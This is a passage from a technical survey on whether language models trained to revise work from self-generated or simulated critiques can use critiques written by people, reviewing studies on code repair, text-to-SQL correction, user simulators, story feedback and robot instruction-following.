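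In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model answers mathematics problems and critiques its own answers, and a filter uses the known answers to keep only the correct critiques. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce such a critique from the question and the answer. This trains the model to find errors but gives it no practice at responding when someone else points one out. At test time it answers ordinary questions with no outside critique. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 58.5% to 61.7% over four tests. A control trained on the same quantity of the model's own correct answers reached 59.1%, so the critiques contributed something. The smallest model gained half a point. A later reinforcement learning stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 65.1%, but GPT-4o supplied the rewards,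 so this stage did not rely on self-generated feedback alone.

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise trains on critiques and tests on direct answers, and *Critique-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the critic. *RefineRL* (2026) instead trains the model to revise draft solutions to competitive programming problems. Some drafts come with a report of a failed test, and others with a sceptical self-review. The self-reviewed drafts include programs that already pass every test, sampled at half the rate of failing ones, so the corrector is also trained on criticism of code that needs no repair.

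### Does a self-critique contain anything to learn from?

There is a general argument that training on self-critiques need not teach a model to use critiques at all. Let $y^*$ be the right answer. A model that critiques its own draft sees only $x$ and $y_0$, so whatever it writes depends on those two and on the randomness of sampling. It follows that

$$p(y^* \mid x, y_0, f) = p(y^* \mid x, y_0).$$

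A critique the model wrote itself adds no evidence about the right answer beyond what the task and the draft provide. An ideal reviser with unlimited computation would do just as well without it. A model can therefore be trained on such critiques without learning to use them.

The argument is strongest when the model lacks a fact it needs. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls self-critique circular and notes that a model cannot use its internal feedback to identify information it doesn't know.

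Unlike an ideal reviser, a real corrector may benefit from a self-critique in the way that people benefit from writing out the steps when they multiply two large numbers. The steps contain nothing that the two numbers didn't already determine, but most people still need them. Qu and colleagues found some support for this idea. Over the course of training, right answers became easier for the model to predict with its earlier attempts in its context than when it had to answer directly. They expected no such benefit on questions of pure knowledge, where they thought the training would only encourage the model to make things up.

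Madaan and colleagues have more direct evidence, from models with no special training. They compared revisions made after a specific self-critique, a generic one and none. An ideal reviser would do equally well in all three cases, because the critic had no more information than the reviser. But on a task of inventing acronyms, the scores were 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0 respectively. On making programs faster, they were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, and on rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, 43.2, 31.2 and 0. So the content of the critique made a difference. In mathematics, revising gained at most 0.2 points, because the feedback rarely found a problem. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

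Hu and colleagues tested how much critiques contribute by removing them from the training data. Their 13-billion-parameter model originally won 78.9% of comparisons with GPT-3.5. It won 84.2% after training on revisions alone and 88.7% after training on both critiques and revisions. Revisions alone therefore produced about half of the gain.

Those critiques came from GPT-4, which also saw only the task and the draft. The equation above therefore still holds, and an ideal reviser would learn nothing from the critiques. But Tulu2 is far from ideal, and GPT-4 can point out things that Tulu2's parameters don't contain, so a stronger critic does in effect give a weak corrector new information. The equation does not hold for a simulated teacher, because its critique also depends on information that only the teacher can see.

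### What filtering for success teaches

Filtering can also put information about the right answer into the training data. In many recipes, the model revises its drafts and then trains only on the revisions that turned out right. The following made-up numbers illustrate how this affects a corrector's reliance on critiques.

Suppose that a draft has two possible repairs, each equally likely to be the right one, and that the critique recommends one of them. The corrector follows the critique 60% of the time. Otherwise it guesses, and half of those guesses happen to match the critique. It therefore agrees with the critique in $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$ of cases. Let $a$ be the probability that the critique is right. A revision survives the filter if it agrees with a right critique or disagrees with a wrong one, so among the revisions that survive, the share that agree with their critique is

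$$\frac{0.8\,a}{0.8\,a + 0.2\,(1-a)}.$$

If critiques are right half the time, this comes to 80%, the same as before filtering. The filter removes every wrong revision but teaches the corrector nothing about whether to follow critiques, and repeating the process would not help. If critiques are right 90% of the time, agreement rises to $0.72/0.74$, or about 97%, and a model that imitates the surviving data will follow critiques more often. If they are right only 30% of the time, agreement falls to 63%, and the corrector learns to follow them less often.

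Suppose the corrector's own guess is right with probability $g$ and the critique is right with probability $a$. Filtering multiplies the odds that a surviving revision followed its critique by $a/g$, so it strengthens reliance on critiques only if they are right more often than the corrector's own guesses. The same holds for reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers, since the average reward is $a$ for following the critique and $g$ for guessing.

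A model's own critiques are of limited use here, because the model draws on the same knowledge to write the critique and to make the guess. Unless writing the critique helps the model work something out, $a$ and $g$ will be close, and success filtering will barely change how much the model relies on critiques. With a simulated teacher, $a$ can be close to 1. A corrector can therefore also learn a degree of trust that suits one critic and not another. In the study by Olausson and colleagues, for example, the programmers' critiques were right more often than GPT-4's, so a corrector that had learned exactly how far to trust GPT-4 would trust the programmers too little.

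In *ReCrit* (2026), a model answers a science question, and the training program then gives it an opposing, neutral or supportive critique, chosen at random. The reward depends on how the answer's correctness changes, and giving up a right answer under criticism earns less than being wrong throughout. If the choice of critique doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, opposition alone is no evidence of an error, and the best policy is to ignore the critic's stance. This protects against giving in to mistaken users, but it may not prepare the model well for users who complain mostly when something is wrong.

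### What all critiques have in common

The argument for transfer is that the corrector has to produce a repaired draft whoever wrote the critique, and much of that work is the same, so a higher $r$ helps in either case. A corrector that has practised rewriting loops by following its own advice should also be able to rewrite one by following a programmer's advice.

SCoRe provides some evidence that learning to repair one's own drafts carries over to drafts by another model. Kumar and colleagues gave their programming model incorrect programs written by PaLM 2, another language model, and it repaired 60.6% of them, compared with 47.3% before training. A supervised method that pairs wrong answers with right ones did almost as well, at 59.8%, although the same training had made the model worse at revising its own programs. Evidently a model can improve at repairing other models' drafts without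 improving at repairing its own. The test included no critiques, however, so the models had to find the errors as well as repair them, and the scores measure both abilities together.

A corrector that returns its draft unchanged, as the fine-tuned models of Kumar and colleagues often did, also cannot act on anyone's critique. Training that breaks this pattern might help with human critiques too, and there are signs that improvement over several turns can carry over to a different set of problems. After RISE training on MATH, Llama2-7B gained 13.3 points over five turns on GSM8K, where the untrained model gained 0.6. After training on GSM8K, however, it gained only 0.1 points on MATH. Both sets are mathematics, so this tests transfer only between similar tasks. Changing an answer also helps only if the answer was wrong, and most of SCoRe's gain on MATH came from leaving right answers unchanged.

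A corrector can also learn where a critique fits in a revision task. If it trains on sequences of task, draft, critique and revision, a person's critique can later take the place of the model's. In *CriticGen* (2026), a single model scores an answer, diagnoses its weaknesses, writes a suggestion and carries it out, all under the same rubric. Someone could replace the suggestion with their own and leave the rest unchanged, but it is less clear whether the model would follow it equally well. When one model writes both the advice and the revision, the advice only has to work for that model. Bensal and colleagues reward a reflection if the model that wrote it can use it, so a usable reflection would earn the same reward even if it meant little to a person. In their examples, trained reflections are shorter and clearer than untrained ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the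 model can follow a person's less tidy comments.

All of these shared parts could improve while $u$ stays the same. SCoRe and RISE have little chance of raising $u$, because the text between the draft and the revision never changes. A model cannot learn to connect a comment with the right line of a program from a sentence that is identical for every program. The stage of Self-Refinement Tuning that uses GPT-4's critiques does give the model varied comments to read. To check that a reviser uses such comments, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) extends the shuffled-feedback control by comparing the critique that belongs to each draft with a shuffled one, a single generic critique for every draft, and no critique. Hu and colleagues removed critiques but did not swap them, so their 4.5-point difference could come from reading the right critique or merely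 from having written one.

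## How do human critiques differ from critiques written by models?

A corrector is trained on a particular kind of critique, so how well it uses human critiques depends partly on how closely they resemble the ones it was trained on. Human and model critiques can differ in form (length, tone and completeness), content (which errors they raise), information (what the critic knows), reliability (how often they are right) and target (whose mistakes they address). Replacing a human critic with a model usually changes several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

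### An early comparison

Chen and colleagues started with CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, and 974 beginner-level Python tasks. The model wrote 30 programs for each task, and all 30 failed on 321 of the tasks. Annotators critiqued and repaired one failed program for each of these tasks. The researchers kept a critique only if they agreed with it and the repair passed the tests without changing too much of the program.

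Before fine-tuning, CodeGen could barely use these critiques. With an annotator's critique in its prompt, it repaired the program in 2.0% of attempts and had a 13.8% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. With critiques of other programs instead, these figures fell to 0.4% and 4.0%, so the content of the critiques did affect its repairs. Fine-tuning on just 44 human examples raised the success rates to 19% for one attempt and 47% for ten. This large improvement came from training on human critiques rather than self-generated feedback. The test with critiques of other programs used the model before fine-tuning, so it can't separate the effect of better interpretation of critiques from that of better program repair.

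Chen and colleagues used the corrector's successful repairs on 78 tasks to train a second copy of CodeGen to write programs from the task description alone. This final model passed the tests on its first attempt 36% of the time, compared with 26% for CodeGen without this training. When InstructGPT wrote both the feedback and the repairs, the final model scored 19% with one worked example in InstructGPT's prompt and 25% with two. Collecting InstructGPT's feedback on up to 200 tasks did not raise the score to 36%.

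The final model received no feedback at test time, so this experiment compares two sources of training data for a model that writes programs. It doesn't show that correctors learn more from human critiques than from synthetic ones, because InstructGPT replaced the human repairs as well as the critiques. Training on the annotators' own repairs, without a corrector, gave 33%, so much of the benefit may have come from good repairs of CodeGen's own failures. The experiment also doesn't test whether training on synthetic critiques transfers to human ones, because nobody gave human critiques to a corrector trained on InstructGPT's.

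Chen and colleagues also compared the critiques directly. Human critiques averaged 68.9 words and InstructGPT's averaged 24.2. In samples of 50 from each source, the human critiques addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. In InstructGPT's sample, 14% of the critiques wrongly said that nothing needed fixing, and another 8% were unrelated to the program. The human sample contained no such failures, but the researchers had already removed incorrect human critiques. The annotators also knew that every program had failed and could see all its tests. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, reports that InstructGPT's prompt followed the corrector's format, which included only one test. Some of InstructGPT's mistakes may therefore reflect missing information more than poor skill.

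### Length, tone and completeness

Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow as models improved, but the gap in length has reversed. Pădurean, Liut and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, asked students in a beginners' C course at the University of Auckland to act as tutors and comment on faulty programs. Each student first tried to find an input that exposed the bug and then saw a corrected program. The models also received a corrected program, along with a failing test.

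The models' plain prompt just asked for help, while their engineered prompt asked for a friendly hint of a sentence or two, without the answer or any code. Pădurean and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 student comments. The table compares a sample of 300 student comments with the models' comments on 30 programs.

| Source of the comment | Average words | Gives the fix (%) | Names a variable (%) | Correct (%) |
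|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 46.1 | 46.0 | 36.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 411.3 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, hint prompt | 35.6 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain prompt | 256.3 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, hint prompt | 27.8 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on student comments | 47.7 | 71.7 | 40.0 | 86.7 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote about nine times as much as the students. A different prompt can easily shorten the comments, but reproducing the students' variety is harder. The students gave the fix about half the time, whereas the models gave it almost always or almost never, depending on the prompt. A corrector trained on comments that give the fix would mostly practise carrying out instructions, and one trained on hints would mostly practise working out the repair itself, but student comments call for both. After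 fine-tuning, Llama's comments were very close to the students' in average length but still gave the fix more often.

A critique's completeness affects how much the corrector has to do. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran experiments with planted errors and found that a verdict alone helped much less than a comment containing the fix. However, the corrector of Chen and colleagues succeeded less often when a critique addressed more bugs.

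Differences in tone show up most clearly when models play users over several turns. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers of an airline or a shop with 31 simulated users dealing with the same automated agent. The simulated users were more cooperative and more like one another, and they gave all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change approach quietly instead of objecting.

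Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator's resemblance to people from 0 to 100. On communication style, separate groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with one another, while GPT-4o scored 31.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 39.2. These two models wrote the simulated feedback for Han and colleagues and for Pan and colleagues. On reactions to errors, people scored 93.5, GPT-4o 72.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.3, but GPT-5.1 came close to people with 88.1. The people in the study were paid to play a role, and customers with their own money at stake may well be angrier.

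*TRACER* (2026) found similar signs of artificiality in simulated customer-service conversations. Simulated customers based on Gemini and Doubao models lacked human imperfections, such as typos and unfinished sentences, in 93.8% to 98.8% of cases, and gave too much information at once in 78.2% to 87.2%. Real customers wrote briefly and revealed details gradually. A corrector trained with these simulators would get little practice at combining an unfinished complaint with a detail from an earlier message.

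Researchers can also train simulators on real conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes UserLM, a model fine-tuned on the user's side of real chats, as more realistic than prompted models. But the 8-billion-parameter UserLM scored 62.0 overall on the customer-service tasks of Zhou and colleagues, below GPT-4o's 71.2, so the benefit may not extend far beyond the conversations it was trained on. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that simulators give feedback more realistically if they also learn to evaluate each assistant reply from the user's point of view.

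*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators given detailed user profiles can be a cheap and effective substitute for people in evaluating assistants. This more optimistic conclusion conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to. Researchers can use a simulator to rank assistants correctly even if its sentences don't sound human, but a corrector trained on those sentences may learn to depend on their wording.

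### Which errors critics raise

A model's critique may sound perfectly human but address something that a person would not have mentioned. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) collected comments on about 1,300 short stories. They left a quarter of the stories intact and damaged the rest by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences, or translating the story into German and back ten times. Annotators wrote their own feedback before seeing any from the eight models.

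People were more likely than the models to report no problem, especially with intact stories, and they commented more on spelling, grammar and coherence. The models commented more on style and on adding or removing content. Much of the models' advice was reasonable. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's suggestions scored 0.83 for whether they would improve the story, 0.76 for whether they would fix its biggest problem and 0.59 for whether they would repair the deliberate damage. The other models scored lower on all three. The exact proportions of each type of comment are uncertain because Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the critics, also sorted the comments into categories.

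If someone complains that two events in a story are in the wrong order, the corrector has to move a sentence and adjust the text around it. A corrector trained mainly on requests for richer description may have had little practice at this, even if it rewrites paragraphs well.

Critics agree much more when there is a fact to check. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's critiques with people's explanations of why particular sentences in summaries contradicted the source document. GPT-4 identified the same error in 76% of these sentences, a different error in 6%, and no error in 18%. When a separate program first chose which sentences to critique, the figures were 61%, 1% and 38%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from errors that GPT-4 missed, and when it did identify an error, that error matched the person's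 more than 90% of the time. GPT-4 also judged which critiques matched, which may have favoured its own.

Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on GPT-4's critiques, did nearly as well as a larger model when a separate program detected the errors, naming the same error as the person in 58% of sentences. When it had to both detect and describe the errors, the figure fell to 1%. Its critiques quoted the faulty words, explained the error and suggested a correction. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 50 revisions by hand and found that a Llama 3 corrector trained on this format made 96% of the changes the critiques asked for, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and 69% for a trained Llama 2 corrector. These rates are high, but they measure uptake of model-written critiques in a fixed format. The human explanations were used to check the critics.

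### What the critic knows

Ordinary users know what they want but often lack the correct answer. A model playing a user has to infer what the person wanted, though it may have far more knowledge of the subject.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found signs that models playing users push back differently from real users. Huang selected conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, in which a user stated an opinion and the assistant challenged or endorsed it. Models wrote the user's next message, and another model judged whether the real and simulated messages pushed back against the assistant. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model called Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

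Luna's reaction depended much more than real users' reactions on whether the assistant was right. Luna objected 16.2% of the time when the assistant endorsed a claim the judge considered correct, and 58.1% of the time when the judge considered it incorrect. For real users, the rates were 7.2% and 12.2%. Luna was therefore often disputing the opinion of the person it was supposed to be playing. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna explained what was wrong with it.

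The simulators Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 changed their behaviour about as much as real users did when the assistant contradicted them, although they objected far more often overall. Huang also told Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna then objected to 41.3% of endorsements of incorrect claims, down from 56.6%, but objected about as often as before to challenges that the judge considered mistaken. Prompting a model to play an uninformed user therefore does not reliably stop it from using what it knows.

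A corrector trained with a simulator like Luna would often receive expert corrections written as if by the user. Real users more often state a preference or repeat their original claim, so the corrector must decide whether any change is needed.

### How often critiques are right

In the early studies, human critiques were generally better. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on human critiques of summaries. Human raters found the best model's critiques helpful more often than InstructGPT's but substantially less often than people's. The comparison covered only summaries in which people had found a flaw, which gave the human critics an advantage. In the small study by Olausson and colleagues, programmers' comments were obviously wrong much less often than GPT-4's.

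Human critiques contain many mistakes. Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and then judge other people's critiques of those summaries. The writers considered only 73% of the critiques valid. The students in Pădurean and colleagues' experiment were right 77.3% of the time, even though they had seen a corrected program. Students who had found an input that exposed the bug were right 84.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the others.

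With the hint prompt, GPT-4 Turbo was right 96.7% of the time. Llama 3, fine-tuned on the students' comments, was right 86.7% of the time, more often than the students themselves. The models commented on only 30 programs, so small differences mean little. Still, contrary to the old assumption, human feedback isn't always more reliable than model feedback, and its reliability depends on whether the person is a professional programmer or a beginner.

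If a corrector had learned to follow a nearly perfect critic and then received critiques from people like these students, it would act on a wrong critique almost a quarter of the time. It would need practice at rejecting bad advice, and training with a very accurate simulated teacher rarely provides that practice.

The models were also poor at judging whether a draft needed changes. Rashkin and colleagues told them to call a story perfect if they found no problems, but even for the most accurate model, only about half of the stories it called perfect were intact. Annotators also disagreed about which stories were good enough, so some of these judgments were matters of taste.

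A complaint can also be evidence of an error even when its explanation is wrong. Suppose the assistant is right half the time when it challenges a user's opinion. Huang's figures then imply that it is wrong in 70% of the cases where Luna pushes back, but in only 55% of those where a real user does. A corrector trained on Luna's objections would learn to give in to real users too easily. However, Luna belongs to the same family as the model that judged correctness, so the two may share beliefs. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a smaller set of 144 challenges, the figure was 66% for both Luna and the real users, so the difference may come largely from the choice of judge.

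### Whose mistakes the critic addresses

In most of these comparisons, models criticised work they had not written themselves, such as CodeGen's programs, faulty C code or damaged stories. Models may be worse at criticising their own drafts, so these comparisons may overstate the quality of self-generated feedback.

Saunders and colleagues studied models as critics of their own summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful self-critiques, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. Fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries had no flaw that people could find, compared with more than 30% of the strongest model's. But the models seemed able to recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that this gap between recognising and explaining closed as models grew. Training on self-critiques therefore leaves out any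 flaws the model cannot explain.

People also miss flaws. In the deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could read a model's critiques. In summaries written by the model, they found something to criticise in 54% of cases on their own and 78% with the model's help. Human critiques would therefore give a corrector no guidance on some flaws that a model can find.

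People also choose which drafts to criticise. Chen and colleagues' annotators favoured drafts that were easy to fix, and users sometimes leave without commenting. Huang found that users were slightly more likely to leave after a challenge than after an endorsement, so chat logs lack critiques of some answers that people probably disliked.

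## What happened when correctors trained on simulated feedback met human feedback?

Very few experiments have trained correctors on simulated critiques and then tested them on critiques from people. In the two main ones, which concern database queries, adding the best synthetic critiques raised the share of fully corrected queries by about two to six percentage points. Both experiments also trained the correctors on thousands of human critiques, so they show only what synthetic feedback adds to human feedback, not how well it works alone.

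### Making a template sound like a user

Both experiments use SPLASH, the dataset of crowd workers' corrections from *Speak to your Parser*. The draft queries came from Seq2Struct, a text-to-SQL program that turns plain English questions into database queries. Yan and colleagues' corrector had to write the correct query from the question, a plain English description of the draft query, the table and column names, and the worker's critique. The test questions concern databases that do not appear in training, so memorising column names does not help.

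Yan and colleagues first removed the items in which the draft lacked an entire subquery (a query nested inside another) or contained one it should not have, because they found the human critiques of these drafts too noisy to be useful. One worker wrote only "don't repeat". Removing these items cut the training set from 7,481 items to 6,829 and the test set from 962 to 870. It also made the test easier than ordinary use, because people who get a badly wrong query will still write critiques like that one.

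To produce a simulated critique, a program first compared the draft with the correct query and filled in a template for each difference. The simulator, a fine-tuned copy of the language model T5, then rewrote the filled-in templates to sound like a user. It was trained on SPLASH, with the template text in its input and the worker's critique as its target.

One question is how many dogs went through any treatments, and the draft query counts the rows in a table of breeds. The template feedback is to "use treatments table in place of breeds table" and to count distinct dogs instead of rows. The worker wrote only "Change breeds table with treatments table," which left the corrector to find the other half of the repair. The simulator's feedback begins "you need to use treatments table" and also specifies counting distinct dogs. Its phrasing is closer to a person's than the template's is, but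 it gives the whole repair because the simulator works from the correct query.

Yan and colleagues used a scoring program to choose between versions of the simulator. They had trained the program to rate human critiques above copies with a wrong table or column name. On simulated critiques of 50 drafts, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with human ratings. Two standard measures of text similarity did worse, at 0.03 and 0.08. Because these correlations are weak, the effect on a corrector is a better way to judge the simulator.

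### What the simulated critiques added

Yan and colleagues ran a second text-to-SQL program, EditSQL, on the training questions and had the simulator write critiques of its mistakes, which gave them about 2,400 more training examples. They then compared three correctors. The first trained on the human critiques in SPLASH, the second on the human critiques plus template critiques of EditSQL's mistakes, and the third on the human critiques plus the simulated critiques. They tested all three on critiques written by people.

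The strictest measure is the share of drafts that the corrector repaired completely. Progress gives credit for partial repairs. If the draft needs $d_0$ changes to become the correct query and the revision still needs $d_1$, progress is

$$\frac{d_0 - d_1}{d_0},$$

averaged over all the drafts. A revision that makes three of four necessary changes scores 75%. One that turns a single mistake into three scores −200%, so a few badly damaged queries can pull the average down a long way. The table gives all results as percentages.

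| Test set and training data | Fully corrected | Progress | Made better | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLASH: human critiques only | 31.15 | 38.26 | 71.03 | 12.30 |
| SPLASH: human and template | 31.15 | 37.68 | 71.49 | 14.82 |
| SPLASH: human and simulated | 33.10 | 41.60 | 74.14 | 11.49 |
| EditSQL: human critiques only | 25.70 | 23.23 | 59.86 | 23.23 |
| EditSQL: human and template | 25.70 | 15.68 | 56.69 | 26.05 |
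| EditSQL: human and simulated | 29.22 | 23.99 | 61.97 | 19.71 |

On SPLASH, the simulated critiques raised the number of full corrections from 271 to 288 out of 870, a gain of 17. The EditSQL percentages fit a test set of about 284 drafts, so the gain there would be about 10 corrections. Yan and colleagues used a single random seed and report no significance test, so either gain could be partly luck. They also describe improvements of 5–8% on the partial measures for EditSQL, but those figures match the gap between the simulated and template critiques. Compared with human critiques only, the improvements are 0.8, 2.1 and 3.5 points.

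The template critiques didn't change the number of full corrections on either test, and they seem to have done harm on EditSQL's mistakes. The size of the harm is uncertain. Progress fell from 23.23 to 15.68, but 23.23 is also listed in the same row as the share of queries made worse, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. The other columns show smaller declines of about three points each.

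Unless the result is a fluke, the wording of the critiques mattered. The 2,400 examples brought new drafts as well as new critiques, and some combinations of errors that are rare in SPLASH appear in both EditSQL's training and test mistakes, so the corrector may have improved by learning to repair the kinds of mistake that EditSQL makes. But the corrector with template critiques trained on those same mistakes, with the same correct queries as targets, and repaired no more drafts than before. Yan and colleagues suspect that templates describe errors so differently from real users that they hinder learning to read natural feedback.

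This is the study's best evidence that simulated critiques can improve a corrector's use of human ones, but it is also the result that depends most on human data. The simulator learned its wording from 6,829 human critiques, so Yan and colleagues used the workers' writing twice, once directly and once to word new examples. A model critiquing its own drafts has no such examples of how users write unless someone trains it on their critiques. Yan and colleagues also ran no control with shuffled or missing critiques, so the only evidence that the corrector used people's critiques better is the comparison with templates.

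### Fewer human critiques

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues kept only 20%, 10% or 5% of the human critiques in SPLASH. They trained the simulator on those critiques and had it write critiques for the remaining drafts. The drafts and correct queries stayed the same, so new kinds of mistake can't explain the results.

The correctors trained on simulated feedback did about as well as one trained on all the human critiques. The scoring program gave 0.497 to feedback from the simulator trained on only 5% of the data, compared with 0.535 for feedback from the simulator trained on all of it. Template critiques also helped this time, though less than simulated ones. Perhaps templates teach the basic task to a corrector that has seen few examples, but distract it once plenty of human critiques are available.

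A saving of 95% is a strong result for anyone paying annotators, but it doesn't extend to the correct queries, since the simulator needs one for every draft it criticises. The result also doesn't show what happens with no human critiques at all. A few hundred may be enough to teach both the simulator and the corrector how users write, so removing the last few hundred could hurt performance much more than removing the first few thousand.

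### An earlier success with templates

Two years earlier, Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021) had found in *NL-EDIT* that template critiques did help. They took 8,099 questions with correct queries, damaged copies of each query with up to four random edits, and used templates to describe how to undo the damage. This produced 50,000 examples in which both the drafts and the critiques were artificial. A corrector trained on these examples and then on SPLASH fully corrected 41.17% of the 962 test drafts, compared with 35.01% for one trained for the same number of steps on SPLASH alone. The difference is about 59 drafts.

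These scores are higher than those of Yan and colleagues partly because the marking ignored the specific values in a query's conditions, such as a name or a date, which Yan and colleagues did mark.

Several differences could explain why templates helped here. There were about twenty times as many artificial examples. The model also trained on them first, which Elgohary and colleagues had found in early trials to work better than mixing them with the human examples. Part of their model started with no training, so it had more basic skills to learn than T5 did. The researchers also based the templates on the most frequent wordings in the human critiques of the SPLASH training set.

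What the corrector learned from the 50,000 artificial examples is less clear. Elgohary and colleagues trained another version that never received critiques, and it still corrected 19.81% of the test drafts. Nearly all of that came from the artificial examples; SPLASH added less than a percentage point. The artificial examples had evidently taught the model to find errors by comparing the question with the account of the query. If a question asks for the three oldest players and the account doesn't mention a limit of three, the model can detect the mistake without a critique.

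The full corrector does use human critiques, since it succeeds about twice as often as the version without them. But some of its six-point gain from artificial data may come from getting better at finding errors unaided ($q$) rather than at following a person's critique ($u$). To separate the two, Elgohary and colleagues would have needed a fourth corrector, with neither critiques nor artificial data. Their published comparisons include neither this corrector nor the full corrector's score on human critiques after the artificial stage, before it had trained on any human critiques. That score would have directly measured transfer from templates to people.

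The corrector's remaining mistakes suggest that templates cannot teach it to match a person's wording to the database. When one critique read "make sure that player are left handed", the corrector added a condition on the player's birth date instead of using the column "hand". Elgohary and colleagues inspected failures on drafts with a single error and attributed 15% to critiques that were wrong or did not describe an edit. In another 29%, the corrector made the right change but added irrelevant ones. Most of the rest were failures to connect the critique with the right table or column. Templates give no practice at this because they fill their gaps with the exact names from the database.

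People's critiques also depend on their context. "Find last name" could mean that the last name should replace the first name or be added to it, and only the question, which asks for full names, shows that it should be added. Workers used the wording of the explanation they had read, so none of them used the SQL term "group by", and some referred to the explanation's steps by number. A corrector trained only on self-contained critiques would not learn to use this context.

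Elgohary and colleagues then gave their corrector human critiques of other programs' mistakes, collected in the same way. It corrected 28.0% of EditSQL's drafts, 22.7% of TaBERT's and 21.3% of those by RAT-SQL, the strongest of the three. The critiques were about as long as those in SPLASH, and the drafts needed about as many changes. But stronger programs fail mostly on complicated questions, and Elgohary and colleagues suspect that the corrector had trouble locating the error in a long account. So a corrector's success rate can fall by a third to a half even when the critics write in the same style. Yan and colleagues may have gained more on EditSQL's mistakes than on Seq2Struct's because their simulated critiques addressed this problem.

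### Talking to robots

In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) came closer to training on synthetic feedback alone. Their robots clear tables, make sandwiches and pick groceries from a shelf. One model takes the camera images and the user's latest remark and outputs a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", which a second model carries out.

To train the first model, operators steered the robots by remote control, and the researchers divided the recordings into steps of one to three seconds, which people labelled. The researchers then showed each step to a large vision-language model, a language model that can also read images, and asked it what request or interruption a user might have made just before. If the robot was about to pick up lettuce, the vision-language model might write, "Can you add some lettuce for me?" This simulated a teacher's feedback by starting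 with the right response and generating a remark that would call for it.

In the tests, users spoke or typed remarks to the robots during the task. A robot whose training data included the synthetic remarks put a bowl back when told "that's not trash" and stopped when told to leave the rest. A version trained only on the labels tended to ignore such remarks and put in ingredients that the user had ruled out, such as pickles. For each method, a person who did not know which version was running scored 20 trials of each task. One score was the share of the robot's chosen commands that fitted both the user's words and the scene, which is close to a measure of uptake.

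This result fits the definition of transfer better than the database experiments do, because the added training remarks were all synthetic and the improvement was in responding to live ones. But the version trained without them had no practice with interruptions, so training on even crude synthetic remarks might have beaten it. The synthetic data also included opening requests, and because both were removed at once, we can't tell how much the interruptions contributed. The result would be stronger evidence if the corrections had come from strangers rather than people who knew what the robot could do.

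Acting on a remark is also simpler for these robots than for a corrector, because a robot has to choose the right command from a limited range of skills, while a corrector has to rewrite part of a draft and leave the rest intact.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a gain with people in a related task. A model was trained in simulation to ask questions when a request leaves something out, and people then answered its questions. Four measures tracked how much closer the result came to reference images and descriptions. The trained model did significantly better than the untrained one on all four after people had answered three to five questions, but on none after zero or one.

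We would expect this pattern if the model had learned to use the interaction and not just to make better first guesses. But the estimates for each number of answers are noisy, so the lack of a significant difference at zero answers is weak evidence that there was no difference. The model also chose the questions, so it may have learned to ask better ones without getting better at understanding the replies. Asking better questions would not help it with critiques that people volunteer.

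### From human training to model critiques

Experiments in the opposite direction train a corrector on human critiques and then test it on critiques from models. They are easier to run because nobody has to write critiques during the test, and they can show how much a change of author matters.

Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, paid crowd workers to find factual errors in one-sentence news summaries, write instructions for fixing them, and correct the summaries. The instructions followed six templates, such as "remove" or "replace", so these human critiques were unusually uniform. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter corrector on the 701 faulty summaries in the training set. People who checked 100 of its revisions judged that 91% followed the instructions.

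Liu and colleagues then replaced the workers' instructions with ones written by three models. One was a critic they had trained on the workers' instructions, and the others were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with no special training. The table also includes a separate corrector that trained and worked without instructions. Similarity measures how closely the wording matches the worker's own repair, on a scale up to 100. The last two columns are automatic measures of factual accuracy, where higher is better.

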